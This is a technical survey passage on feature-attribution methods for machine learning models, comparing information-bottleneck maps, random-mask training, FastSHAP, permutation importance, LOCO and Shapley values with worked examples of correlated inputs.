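A frozen network treats noise as signal. Suppose a frozen model computes $2x_1 + x_2$ exactly, and an analyst replaces $x_1$ with noise of the same mean and variance. The model's average squared error is then 8. A model trained with the noise would learn to ignore it, and its error would be 4. If the analyst instead replaces $x_1$ with a mixture of one quarter signal and three quarters noise ($\lambda = ¼$), the frozen model's error is 4.5, so it would do better if the replacement were always zero. A model trained on the same mixture could use the remaining information to reduce its error to 3.6.

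A region's score in a frozen network depends on how well the network tolerates noise as well as on how much information the region holds. Matching the noise to the mean and variance of each feature makes the altered features more realistic, but the network has still never trained on such mixtures. Adding the bottleneck during training avoids this problem and gives a better measure of the information the data can provide. This approach cannot explain the decisions of a network already in use, because it trains new encoders and a new prediction network. IBA can explain such decisions, and it gives a separate map for each image, whereas the Distributed Information Bottleneck describes the whole dataset.

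### Later versions for frozen networks

IBA's grid is much coarser than the image, so enlarging it blurs the map. Adding the noise at an earlier layer gives a finer grid, but the formula then overestimates the information more, because the features there are further from the independent normal distributions it assumes. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a photograph of a broom. The broom gradually disappears from the map as the bottleneck moves towards the input.

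InputIBA, a method by Zhang and colleagues, starts with an ordinary IBA search at a deep layer. It then looks for a pattern of noise on the pixels that would produce the same distribution of features at that layer, and uses this pattern as the starting assumption for a final search on the input itself. This last step does not rely on a grid, so the method also works on text. Zhang and colleagues applied it to a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative.

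Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Attribution*, removed the need to assume a normal distribution. Diffusion models generate images by learning to remove noise, and the researchers used such a noise-removing network to measure information. They relied on a known formula,

$$I(\gamma) = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^{\gamma} \mathrm{mmse}(\gamma')\, d\gamma'$$

where $\gamma$ is the ratio of signal to noise and $\mathrm{mmse}$ is the average squared error of the best possible reconstruction of the original from its noisy version. For the Gaussian component at the start of this section, $\gamma = 1/s^2$ and the lowest error is $1/(1+\gamma)$. The integral is then $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 + 1/s^2)$, the earlier formula with a natural logarithm in place of $\log_2$.

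First, one network sets a noise level for every pixel, adding as much noise as it can while the frozen classifier still recognises the image. The noise-removing network then estimates the reconstruction error at a range of noise levels, and the sum of these errors is each pixel's score. To test the scores, Chen and colleagues started from an image of pure noise and restored the highest-scoring pixel values until the classifier was confident enough. They reported that their method needed less than 3% of the values, compared with at least 13% for the other methods. The test measures how many values are enough for one frozen classifier given a mostly noisy image. It does not show that a new classifier could learn the task from 3% of the pixel values.

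In *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* (2025), Hong and colleagues applied IBA at different layers of a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and passes information between them. The layer that gave the best explanation varied from image to image, so they put bottlenecks on several layers at once, with a shared setting for how much information to let through.

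The choice of $\beta$ remains a problem. *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, a 2025 paper on models that combine images and text, points out that $\beta$ strongly affects the maps from earlier bottleneck methods. It also argues that the scores do not directly reflect how each feature relates to the output, because they are calculated from the noise left after the search. The Distributed Information Bottleneck depends less on any one value of $\beta$ because it reports results for the whole range of values.

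### Bottlenecks inside a vision transformer

Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, returned to adding noise during training. He argued that post hoc bottlenecks may not describe a network faithfully, because they test it under conditions that differ from those of its training. He trained small vision transformers from scratch with a bottleneck on each of their 36 attention heads. These heads pass information between patches, so the penalty applied to that communication and not to the patches themselves. $\beta$ stayed fixed throughout each model's training, unlike in the single sweep on the bicycle data.

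The task was to classify photographs into 100 categories. Without communication between patches, the network in effect makes a separate prediction from each patch and combines them. This version was right 69.2% of the time, compared with 78.2% for an ordinary transformer of the same size. With about 0.14 bits per patch, accuracy rose by one or two percentage points, and with about 1.4 bits per patch it rose by roughly two more. The bit figures are also upper limits from the KL penalty. Models with the bottlenecks but no penalty came within about one point of the ordinary transformer, so the bottlenecks themselves slightly reduced accuracy.

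Murphy also mapped the bits at each patch. The maps look like saliency maps, but they show how much information each patch receives through attention. A patch that receives no bits can still affect the classification through its own vote.

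## Can one model be trained to cope with any missing input?

A LOCO score measures what the temperature adds when every other input is available. To find out what the temperature adds to the hour alone, or to the season alone, an analyst has to train more models, up to one for every subset of the inputs.

*Random-mask training* replaces all of these models with one. It hides a different random set of components in each training example, so the model learns to predict from whatever is left. An analyst can later hide any components without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input, and can compute LOCO scores, marginal importance and Shapley values by changing the mask, without retraining the model.

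### What the best masked model predicts

The model must be able to distinguish a hidden component from a real value. If 0 stands for a missing temperature, a broken thermometer looks the same as a real reading of 0°C. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) described two solutions in *Explaining by Removing*: use a replacement value that never occurs in the data, or give the model the mask as an extra input. *A dynamic risk score for early prediction of cardiogenic shock* (2023) takes the second approach to rank 70 inputs of a medical model. It sets each hidden measurement to 0 and a separate indicator to −1.

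Let $S$ be the set of visible components and $q(y \mid x_S, S)$ the probability that the model gives to outcome $y$. If a program draws the masks without looking at the examples, the average log loss splits into one term for each subset:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(Y \mid X_S, S)\big] = \sum_S p(S)\; \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\big[-\log_2 q(Y \mid X_S, S)\big]$$

A flexible enough model can minimise each term separately, because the mask shows which subset it has received. For any particular visible values $x_S$, the expected loss is

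$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x_S)\log_2 q(y \mid x_S, S) = H(Y \mid X_S = x_S) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x_S)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x_S, S)\big)$$

The entropy does not depend on the model. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. The best masked model therefore predicts the true distribution of outcomes given the visible inputs, for every subset at once. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proved this in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) for masks that hide each component with 50% probability. Other mask distributions have the same optimum if every subset can occur. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average outcome given the visible inputs.

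In the example where the outcome depends on whether two coins differ, the best masked model predicts the outcome with certainty when it receives both coins and assigns each outcome a probability of 50% otherwise. It therefore gives each coin the same LOCO score and marginal importance as separately trained models would.

### Where a real model falls short

The KL term measures how far a real model is from the optimum. A single set of parameters has to handle every subset, and some subsets hardly ever occur in training. With 70 components and a 50% chance of hiding each, more than 99% of masks leave between 23 and 47 visible. The model almost never trains on inputs with only one component visible, which marginal importance requires, or with 69 or 70 visible, which LOCO requires.

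Covert and colleagues avoided this by first drawing how many components to show, with every number equally likely, and then choosing which ones. One example in 71 would then have all 70 components. The remaining errors bias the scores in the same way as badly trained LOCO models do.

Jethani and colleagues measured the shortfall on three artificial datasets with 11 inputs each. They trained a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets and compared these with a single masked model called EVAL-X. Both predicted the outcome from the inputs selected by each of four explanation methods. On the first dataset, EVAL-X's AUC was 0.011 to 0.027 lower than that of the separate models. On the other two, it was at most 0.005 lower. The researchers reported that the ranking of the four methods stayed the same, but the bottom two changed places on the first dataset only. The result is reassuring for small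 tables, but the test cannot be repeated with 70 inputs, which have about $10^{21}$ subsets.

### Imitating a model or learning from outcomes

EVAL-X learns from true outcomes. A *surrogate* is also a separate model trained on masked inputs, but it learns to reproduce the original model's predictions. Its optimum is the average prediction of the original model given the visible inputs:

$$g^*(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

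This is the conditional replacement rule for Shapley values. If the original model were ideal, the surrogate and EVAL-X would have the same optimum, but the original's mistakes make their optima differ. Suppose a bicycle model predicts 300 rentals on every snowy day, when the true average is 50. If the only available input is that it is snowing, the best surrogate predicts 300, while the best EVAL-X model, which is trained on outcomes, predicts 50. An engineer looking for faults in the original model needs the surrogate's prediction, and a city planner needs EVAL-X's.

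| Model trained on masked inputs | Learns from | What its scores describe |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | The original model's predictions | The original model, through an imitation |
| Separate evaluator, such as EVAL-X | True outcomes | The data, as far as a new model can use them |
| Model trained with masks and then put to use | True outcomes | That model itself |

Covert and colleagues classified 26 explanation methods by how they remove components, which model behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the results. Separate models, random-mask training and surrogates are ways of removing components that approximate conditional replacement. They also proved that conditional replacement is the only way to extend a model to partial inputs without breaking the laws of probability.

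A surrogate is not suitable for every question. Like other forms of conditional replacement, it can assign importance to an input that the original model does not use. It can also approximate the original model poorly, so its errors may be mistaken for properties of the original.

### FastSHAP

A surrogate makes it possible to evaluate any subset, but Shapley values still require many subsets for every prediction. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained a second network, the explainer, to output the Shapley values directly. The method has three steps:

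1. Train a surrogate on randomly masked inputs. Its probability for the class under study is $v_x(S)$.
2. Train the explainer, which receives the complete input $x$ and outputs a score $\phi_i(x)$ for each component. Its training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,S}\Big[\big(v_x(S) - v_x(\varnothing) - \textstyle\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

3. Run the explainer once on each new input.

The second step draws masks according to the KernelSHAP weights. If the scores must also add up to the total change in the output, the best possible explainer gives exact Shapley values, even though it is never trained on them. In the earlier picture of a dog, the output is 1 if the ear or the nose is visible. The two scores must add up to 1, so the ear's score can be written as $a$ and the nose's as $1 - a$. Showing only the ear gives a squared error of $(1-a)^2$, and showing only the nose gives $a^2$. The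 sum of these errors is lowest at $a = ½$, which is the Shapley value of both the ear and the nose.

Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP on tables of census, bankruptcy and news data. KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 runs of the model per prediction to match the accuracy of one run of FastSHAP's explainer, though FastSHAP must first train two networks.

They also compared two versions of KernelSHAP on images, one that replaced hidden regions with zeros and one that used the surrogate. To judge the scores, they removed the highest-scoring regions in steps and measured how often a masked imitation of the classifier still gave the original answer. They then repeated the test keeping only the highest-scoring regions. The table gives the area under each accuracy curve for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes.

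| Method | Removing the top regions (lower is better) | Keeping only the top regions (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP with zeros | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| KernelSHAP with the surrogate | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 |

Using the surrogate improved KernelSHAP on both measures. But the test used a model trained on random masks, so it favoured scores computed by treating missing regions the same way. FastSHAP did best at finding regions whose removal changed the answer, but not at finding regions that were sufficient on their own.

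### How a mask can give away the answer

The derivation of the optimum assumed that the masks were independent of the examples. Two earlier methods, L2X and INVASE, break that assumption. In both, a selector network takes the whole input and chooses a few components to pass to a predictor network. The two networks train together to predict well from as few components as possible.

Suppose the task is to tell cats from dogs, and every picture has black corners. The selector can learn to show the top left corner if it recognises a cat and the top right corner if it recognises a dog. The predictor receives one black pixel, whose value is useless, but it can learn to answer "cat" when the pixel is at the top left and "dog" when it is at the top right. It is then right whenever the selector is. The resulting explanation is that a black corner identifies the animal, although the selector identified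 it from the rest of the picture.

Jethani and colleagues found this behaviour in L2X on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The predictor classified 96.0% of the digits correctly from a single pixel. Given the same pixels, EVAL-X was 11.4% accurate, close to the 10% expected from guessing. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so there are more than enough positions for the choice of pixel to encode which of the ten digits the image shows. They proved that if the input fully determines the class and has at least as many components as there are classes, the best solution for such a pair of networks never selects more than one component.

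Joint training can also leave out an input that decides which other inputs matter. The researchers gave the example of patients with chest pain. If a patient's troponin level is abnormal, which is a sign of heart injury, heart scans are the best guide to the risk of death. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can read the troponin level and pass only the relevant image to the predictor. The predictor can then infer from the type of image whether the level was abnormal, so troponin never appears in the explanation.

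Random-mask training guards against both problems. The researchers' method, REAL-X, still trains a selector, but its predictor learns only from random masks. In the example of cats and dogs, these masks reveal each corner equally often for both animals. A visible black corner therefore gives the predictor no information about which animal is shown, and the selector has to choose pixels whose values are informative.

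| Method (MNIST) | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Each of the three artificial datasets had an input that worked like troponin. REAL-X selected that input every time, while L2X and INVASE selected it in 24% to 62% of cases. Two radiologists also ranked four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether the visible regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29. This shows that the selections made medical sense, but a classifier could still rely on something a radiologist would ignore.

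EVAL-X is a useful check because it is trained on random masks. A model retrained on the selector's own masks could learn to predict the answer from which inputs are hidden, and remove-and-retrain tests share this weakness. FastSHAP avoids the problem because its explainer only scores components and doesn't choose the masks. Training on random masks doesn't stop a selector that has seen the whole picture from showing the pixels that favour its answer and hiding those that count against it.

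Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, criticised EVAL-X for depending on how an image is divided into components. Suppose two kinds of image differ at ten pixels, and any one of these is enough to tell the two kinds apart. Hiding nine of the pixels has no effect on accuracy. But if the images were described in coordinates that put the whole difference into one number, hiding that number would make the two kinds indistinguishable. The objection applies to any method that hides whole components, including LOCO.

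### Training the deployed model on incomplete inputs

A separate evaluator is unnecessary if the model that people will use was trained on incomplete inputs, but most image classifiers were not. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed that blacking out parts of a photograph can push a convolutional network towards unrelated classes, which they called *missingness bias*. An explanation method that blacks out regions therefore measures the effect of the black patches as well as the effect of losing what they cover. A vision transformer can leave out the missing patches altogether, and the researchers found that this reduced the bias.

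Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, changed the training instead. In about half of the training batches, they set random pixels and small squares of the images to zero. This lowered the classifiers' accuracy slightly, from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food101, a set of food photographs.

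They then tested attribution methods by deleting pixels from each image in two orders, highest attribution score first and lowest first. With a good method, the class score should drop quickly in the first order and slowly in the second, so they measured the area between the two curves. Random attribution scores give an area of zero. The table shows the results on Food101. "Signed" means the attribution scores keep their plus and minus signs.

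| Attribution method | Ordinary training | Training with deleted pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Gradient times input, signed | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| SmoothGrad times input, signed | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 31.2 | 31.3 |

SmoothGrad-Squared scored highest with ordinary training but far below the signed methods with the new training. Deleting pixels with negative scores should raise the class score, because those pixels should be evidence against the class. It did so only in the networks trained with deleted pixels. Brocki and Chung suspected that the disturbance from the deletions had hidden this effect in the ordinary networks. This is plausible, but the two columns come from different networks with different gradients, so some of the improvement may have come from the new networks being easier to explain rather than from a more reliable test.

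Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) applied a similar idea to text in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. Their models had already learned in their original training to fill in words hidden behind a placeholder. Fine-tuning for a new task normally uses complete sentences, so they added random masking at that stage too. A user can then hide the words that an attribution method ranks highest and measure the effect on the deployed model itself, without retraining it or building an imitation of it. In tests on 16 datasets, attribution methods that work by hiding words became consistently more accurate at identifying what the model relied on.

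Both kinds of training must happen before a model goes into use. If a company cannot retrain its model, an outside analyst can still train a surrogate to imitate the model's predictions, but the explanations are then only as good as the surrogate's match to the model.

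## Why can the two approaches disagree about the same input?

The two approaches can disagree because a retrained model can learn to replace a missing input with information from the others, while a fixed model can't. The more information the inputs share, the more their scores can differ between the two approaches.

### Two correlated inputs

Suppose an outcome is the sum of two inputs plus random noise:

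$$y = x_1 + x_2 + \epsilon$$

The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $r$. With enough data, a model trained with squared error learns to predict $x_1 + x_2$.

The gradient for $x_1$ is 1 at any correlation because it measures the effect of a small change in $x_1$ while $x_2$ stays the same. Permutation replaces $x_1$ with a value $x_1'$ from another example. This changes the prediction by $x_1' - x_1$, the difference between two independent values that each have a variance of 1, so the average squared error also rises by the same amount, 2, at any correlation.

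A model retrained without $x_1$ can estimate it from $x_2$. The best estimate is $r x_2$, so the retrained model predicts $(1 + r)x_2$. The error in estimating $x_1$ has variance $1 - r^2$, which is the LOCO score.

The same happens with partial information. Suppose the model receives $x_1$ plus independent noise with a variance of 1. The fixed model passes the noise into its prediction, which adds 1 to its error. A model trained on the noisy input can use $x_2$ to estimate $x_1$, which leaves a variance of $v = 1 - r^2$, and the noisy reading reduces this to $v/(1 + v)$.

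| Alteration | Model | Rise in squared error | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.9$ | $r = -0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle $x_1$ | Fixed | $2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Add unit-variance noise to $x_1$ | Fixed | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove $x_1$ | Retrained | $1 - r^2$ | 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Add unit-variance noise to $x_1$ | Retrained | $(1 - r^2)/(2 - r^2)$ | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Remove both inputs | Retrained | $2 + 2r$ | 2 | 3.8 | 0.2 |

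At $r = 0.9$, removing either input raises the error by only 0.19, but removing both raises it by 3.8, or 20 times as much. At $r = -0.9$, the inputs nearly cancel, so their sum hardly varies and a model with no inputs has an error only 0.2 higher than the full model's. Shuffling $x_1$ still raises the fixed model's error by 2, because it creates examples where the inputs no longer cancel. On these examples, the fixed model predicts much worse than a model that ignores both inputs.

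*Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (Bladen, Cutler and Wisler, 2025) extended this comparison to linear regression with any number of equally correlated inputs. Permutation importance depended only on an input's coefficient and variance. LOCO also depended on the coefficient, but it shrank towards zero as the inputs became more alike. The square root of permutation importance was proportional to the coefficient, while the square root of LOCO was proportional to the t-statistic, which is the coefficient divided by its standard error. Statisticians have long known that an input that closely resembles another can have a large coefficient and a small t-statistic.

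Bladen and colleagues' formula for LOCO relies on a conjecture about how the remaining inputs take over from the missing one. To test it, they simulated datasets with 3 to 12 inputs and 20 to 2,000 observations. The formulas matched linear regression almost perfectly, apart from some error in small samples. Random forests followed the same trends less closely. The forests' data also came from a linear relationship, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of data.

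### Exact copies

If $r = 1$, then $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ and the outcome is $2x_1$ plus noise. Many models now make identical predictions on every real example, but their post hoc scores are different:

| Model | Gradient for $x_1$ | Permutation importance of $x_1$ | LOCO for $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| $2x_1$ | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| $2x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $5x_1 - 3x_2$ | 5 | 50 | 0 |

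The post hoc scores and LOCO are both correct, but the scores describe four different models and LOCO describes the data, in which $x_1$ adds no information beyond $x_2$. Suppose a city has two thermometers that always agree, and its bicycle model reads only the first. LOCO gives the first thermometer a score of zero, which helps the city decide whether to keep paying for it. But if that thermometer breaks while the model is in use, the predictions will be badly wrong.

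Refitting therefore cannot show which inputs an existing model uses. If $x_1$ is a protected characteristic, such as race, and $x_2$ is a perfect proxy for it, the LOCO score for $x_1$ is zero even if the bank's model uses only $x_1$. The retrained model would be just as accurate because it would use $x_2$ instead.

Refitting can still reveal that a copied input is useful if some of the new models also lack the copy. *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026) describes a method that trains models on small random subsets of the inputs and observations. It can select a useful input that has a perfect copy, because some subsets contain one without the other. However, a useless input can look useful when a subset lacks the useful input it is correlated with. The method counters this by sampling promising inputs more often, so that the useful input is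 usually present. In one simulation, the useless input's chance of being sampled rose at first, then fell below the selection threshold if the correlation was 0.7 or less.

### Inputs that only work together

Copies make LOCO scores add up to less than the value of the inputs together. In the earlier example of two coins, the scores add up to more, because each coin is useless without the other, so removing either one loses a full bit. The outcome in that example is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two coins, with each written as 0 or 1.

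Post hoc methods also show that each bit matters to a model that has learned this rule, but their scores can be hard to interpret. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 99%. Shuffling one bit makes the model wrong half the time, and each wrong answer has a log loss of 6.6 bits. The permutation importance is therefore about 3.3 bits, although the whole outcome contains only 1 bit. If the model gave the correct answer a probability of 99.9%, the score would be about 5 bits. A retrained model would learn to give each answer a probability of 50%, so its log loss would rise by at most 1 bit.

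Averaging gradients can make the same input look unimportant. The function $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ gives the exclusive-or of two bits, and its slope for $x_1$ is $1 - 2x_2$. This slope is 1 when $x_2$ is 0 and −1 when $x_2$ is 1, so its average is zero over a dataset in which the two values of $x_2$ are equally common.

*iLOCO* (2025) proposes a score for pairs of inputs that is meant to detect both copies and interactions. It adds the two LOCO scores and subtracts the increase in loss from removing both inputs together. For the two bits the score is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, and the positive sign indicates an interaction. For the correlated inputs at $r = 0.9$ it is $0.19 + 0.19 - 3.8 = -3.42$, and the negative sign indicates that both inputs are useful but share most of their information. The sign isn't always reliable. At $r = -0.9$ the score is $0.19 + 0.19 - 0.2 = 0.18$, although the two inputs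 add together without interacting.

### Extrapolation under permutation

So far we have assumed that the fixed model captures the relationship between the inputs and the outcome exactly. Real models are reliable only near their training data, and permuting an input can create cases far from that data. Hooker and Mentch describe a medical model that receives both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

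They measured the effect in a simulation with ten inputs, each between 0 and 1:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \epsilon$$

All the inputs were independent except $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose correlation the researchers could set. They generated 2,000 observations, fitted a random forest, a small neural network and a linear regression, and ranked the inputs by permutation importance. They repeated this 50 times (10 according to one figure caption) and averaged the ranks.

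When all the inputs were independent, the three kinds of model ranked them in the order of their coefficients. When the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ was 0.9, the linear regression kept the correct order, but the forests and neural networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger one. This misranking therefore requires both correlated inputs and a flexible model.

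In a second experiment, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8 and varied the sample size from 100 to 5,000. At weak correlations, the forests and networks overrated these two inputs only in small samples. At strong correlations, more data reduced the overrating but did not eliminate it.

To find the cause, Hooker and Mentch trained forests on 200 points with two inputs whose correlation was again 0.9. This time the outcome depended only on $x_1$. The data lay along a diagonal band, from points where both inputs were low to points where both were high. Shuffling $x_2$ spread the test points over the whole square, including the two corners that had held no data.

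A decision tree divides the square into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training points in each rectangle. Suppose shuffling $x_2$ moves a point from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9). The correct prediction is still 0.1, because $x_1$ has not changed. But there are no training points nearby, so the rectangle containing the new point must extend to training points farther away. In some trees it extends down to points where both inputs are low. In others it extends across to points where both are high, and the tree predicts a value close to 0.9. Shuffling $x_2$ therefore changes the forest's predictions, and $x_2$ seems important even though it has no effect on the outcome.

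Neural networks failed differently. In regions without training data, their predictions varied widely from one trained network to the next, which also made the shuffled input appear more important.

Extrapolation only partly explains why $x_1$ and $x_2$ both rose in the ten-input simulation. Hooker and Mentch suggested that the trees also split more often on these two inputs because their combined effect was so strong. Bladen and colleagues gave a similar explanation. A tree splits on one input at a time, so if two inputs with coefficients of 2 are almost identical, either one looks as if it has a coefficient of 4. If the coefficients have the same sign but the inputs are negatively correlated, each input looks weaker instead, because the other hides part of its effect.

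Dishonest developers can also exploit impossible inputs to hide a model's unfairness. Mase and colleagues cited work by Slack and others on an algorithm that made unfair predictions about real people but behaved differently on artificial combinations of inputs. LIME and SHAP test such combinations, so they could make the algorithm look fair.

But extrapolation sometimes matters for how a model will perform. A broken thermometer can report 30 °C in January, and an engineer may want to know what the model would do. Permutation importance is a reasonable test for that kind of failure, but it is a misleading measure of how the outcome depends on the input or how the model treats the inputs it normally receives.

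Gradients use only real inputs and tiny changes, so they don't have this problem, but they can also miss large effects. Hooker and Mentch pointed out that if a model's output jumps at a threshold and no observed example is near that threshold, the gradient can be small for every example even though the predictions vary widely.

### Avoiding impossible inputs

Hooker and Mentch recommended retraining the model without the input, or replacing the input's values with random ones that are consistent with the other inputs. In the two-input example, the second method, called *conditional permutation*, replaces $x_1$ with a random value from a normal distribution with mean $r x_2$ and variance $1 - r^2$. The average squared difference between the original and replacement values is $2(1 - r^2)$, so the score is 0.38 at $r = 0.9$, compared with 2 for ordinary permutation.

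This is exactly twice the LOCO score. *Disentangled Feature Importance* proves that, under squared error, LOCO and half the conditional permutation score have the same target for ideal models, so a method that never retrains the model can agree with one that does. The scores in the two-input example disagree because only some of them count information that an input shares with other inputs.

Conditional permutation avoids retraining, but the analyst has to model how each input depends on all the others. Hooker and Mentch could calculate this dependence exactly in their simulation, but they noted that this is rarely possible with real data. The method also can't show which inputs a model uses when one is a copy of another. If $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$, the only replacement for $x_1$ that is consistent with $x_2$ is its original value, so the score for $x_1$ is zero even for the model $2x_1$.

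In the ten-input simulation, conditional permutation and the retraining methods all ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ lower when the correlation was high, although the coefficients had not changed. In a linear model, an analyst who wants scores that reflect the coefficients can divide each input's score by the variance in that input that the other inputs leave unexplained. For other models, Hooker and Mentch considered the most reliable check to be to remove or shuffle pairs of inputs together and then retrain. They noted that no single-input score measures the importance of a pair.

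Hooker, Mentch and Zhou state their main conclusion in the subtitle of the peer-reviewed version of their paper, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation: variable importance requires at least one more model*.

### LOCO or Shapley values?

LOCO avoids extrapolation, but it can give low scores to whole groups of useful inputs. An analyst who drops every input with a low LOCO score may remove both inputs in a pair with a correlation of 0.9, which raises the error by 3.8 rather than 0.19 or 0.38. The risk is greater in fields such as genetics, where dozens of measurements can reflect the same process and each one may score close to zero.

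Williamson and Feng, who defined a Shapley value from the best achievable performance with each subset of inputs, presented it in 2020 as an answer to this problem. If two inputs are nearly identical and each predicts the outcome by itself, LOCO gives both almost nothing, while the Shapley value gives them equal positive scores. In the running example, $x_1$ reduces the error by $(1 + r)^2$ if it arrives first and by $1 - r^2$ if it arrives second. The average is

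$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 + r)^2 + (1 - r^2)\big] = 1 + r$$

At $r = 0.9$ each input scores 1.9, and together they account for the full 3.8.

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, argued that Shapley values do not remove the effect of correlation. If the outcome depends on one input that has 99 exact copies, each of the 100 inputs gets 1% of the total, and an analyst might conclude that none of them matters. In the running example, the coefficient of $x_1$ is always 1. As the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, the Shapley value of $x_1$ rises from 1 to 1.9 and its LOCO score falls from 1 to 0.19.

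The Shapley value can also give credit to an input with no effect of its own. Suppose the outcome depends only on $x_2$. LOCO then gives $x_1$ a score of zero, but the Shapley value gives it $r^2/2$, or about 0.41 at $r = 0.9$, because $x_1$ is a useful substitute for $x_2$ when it is added before $x_2$.

Verdinelli and Wasserman proposed *decorrelated LOCO*, which is the score an input would have if it were independent of the others and the relationship with the outcome stayed the same. If $\mu(x_1, x_2)$ is the average outcome for given inputs, and $\mu_0(x_2)$ is the average of $\mu(x_1, x_2)$ over all values of $x_1$, the score is

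$$\psi_0 = \iint \big(\mu(x_1, x_2) - \mu_0(x_2)\big)^2\, p(x_1)\,p(x_2)\; dx_1\, dx_2$$

In the running example, $\mu_0(x_2) = x_2$, so the difference inside the brackets is $x_1$ and the score is 1 at any correlation. When the inputs are exact copies, the formula still gives 1 for the model $x_1 + x_2$, but no amount of data could distinguish this model from $2x_1$. Verdinelli and Wasserman accepted this and argued that the confidence interval should then be infinitely wide, since nobody can measure the separate importance of inputs that never differ.

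But the integral includes combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$ that rarely or never occur, so decorrelated LOCO brings back the problem of extrapolation. Verdinelli and Wasserman tested it on four simulated relationships with 10,000 observations each. With random forests, their confidence intervals contained the true value in 75% of runs for one relationship and in 21% or fewer for the other three. A version that assumed a simpler form for the input's effect did better, with 85% or more for three relationships and 30% for the fourth. They concluded that no method did well throughout.

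Two years later, in *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) called correcting for correlation a "Faustian bargain" because it introduces other errors. In one of their simulations, the outcome depended only on an input $w$, and another input was close to $3w^2$. Large values of $w$ never occurred with small values of the other input, and the estimate of decorrelated LOCO was far too low. They now recommended *normalised LOCO* instead, which divides the ordinary score by the variance in the input that the others cannot explain. In the running example this is $(1 - r^2)/(1 - r^2) = 1$ for any correlation short of a perfect one. In non-linear models, correlation can still distort the score.

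They also broadened their case against Shapley values. They questioned why a score should depend on every subset of the inputs, when most subsets produce poor models that nobody would use. They saw no reason for importance scores to add up to a total, particularly if inputs interact. They also found Shapley values hard to interpret, whereas a LOCO score is the increase in error from dropping an input. Normalising LOCO makes it less simple to interpret, though, and the unnormalised score of 0.19 is still the relevant number for someone deciding whether to measure $x_1$ at $r = 0.9$.

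Verdinelli and Wasserman suggested calculating LOCO for groups of inputs. An analyst starts with one input, repeatedly adds the remaining input most correlated with it, and calculates the score for the whole group each time. In the running example, the score would jump from 0.19 to 3.8 when the second input is added, showing that the two inputs are important together. This keeps LOCO's simple meaning but doesn't divide the credit among the inputs in a group.

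Wasserman has since worked on a method that does divide it. A June 2026 version of *Disentangled Feature Importance*, by Du, Roeder and Wasserman, argues that the right score depends on its purpose. Someone choosing which inputs to collect should treat shared information as redundant, as LOCO does, but someone describing which measurements carry a predictive signal may want to credit all of them. The method converts the inputs into independent ones, scores those, and then distributes the scores among the original inputs according to how strongly they are related. In the running example, each input scores $1 + r$, the same as its Shapley value, and the method doesn't require fitting a model to each subset. The scores depend on how the analyst makes the inputs independent, and the researchers warned against using them to decide which inputs to drop.

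## Do attribution maps find the inputs that a retrained model needs?

Retraining can also be used to test post hoc attribution. If an attribution map ranks the pixels of a photograph well, deleting the top-ranked ones should remove most of the information about what the photograph shows. A new network trained on the remains should then predict badly. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, built a test on this idea and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". (This is Sara Hooker. The Hooker of Hooker and Mentch is a different researcher.)

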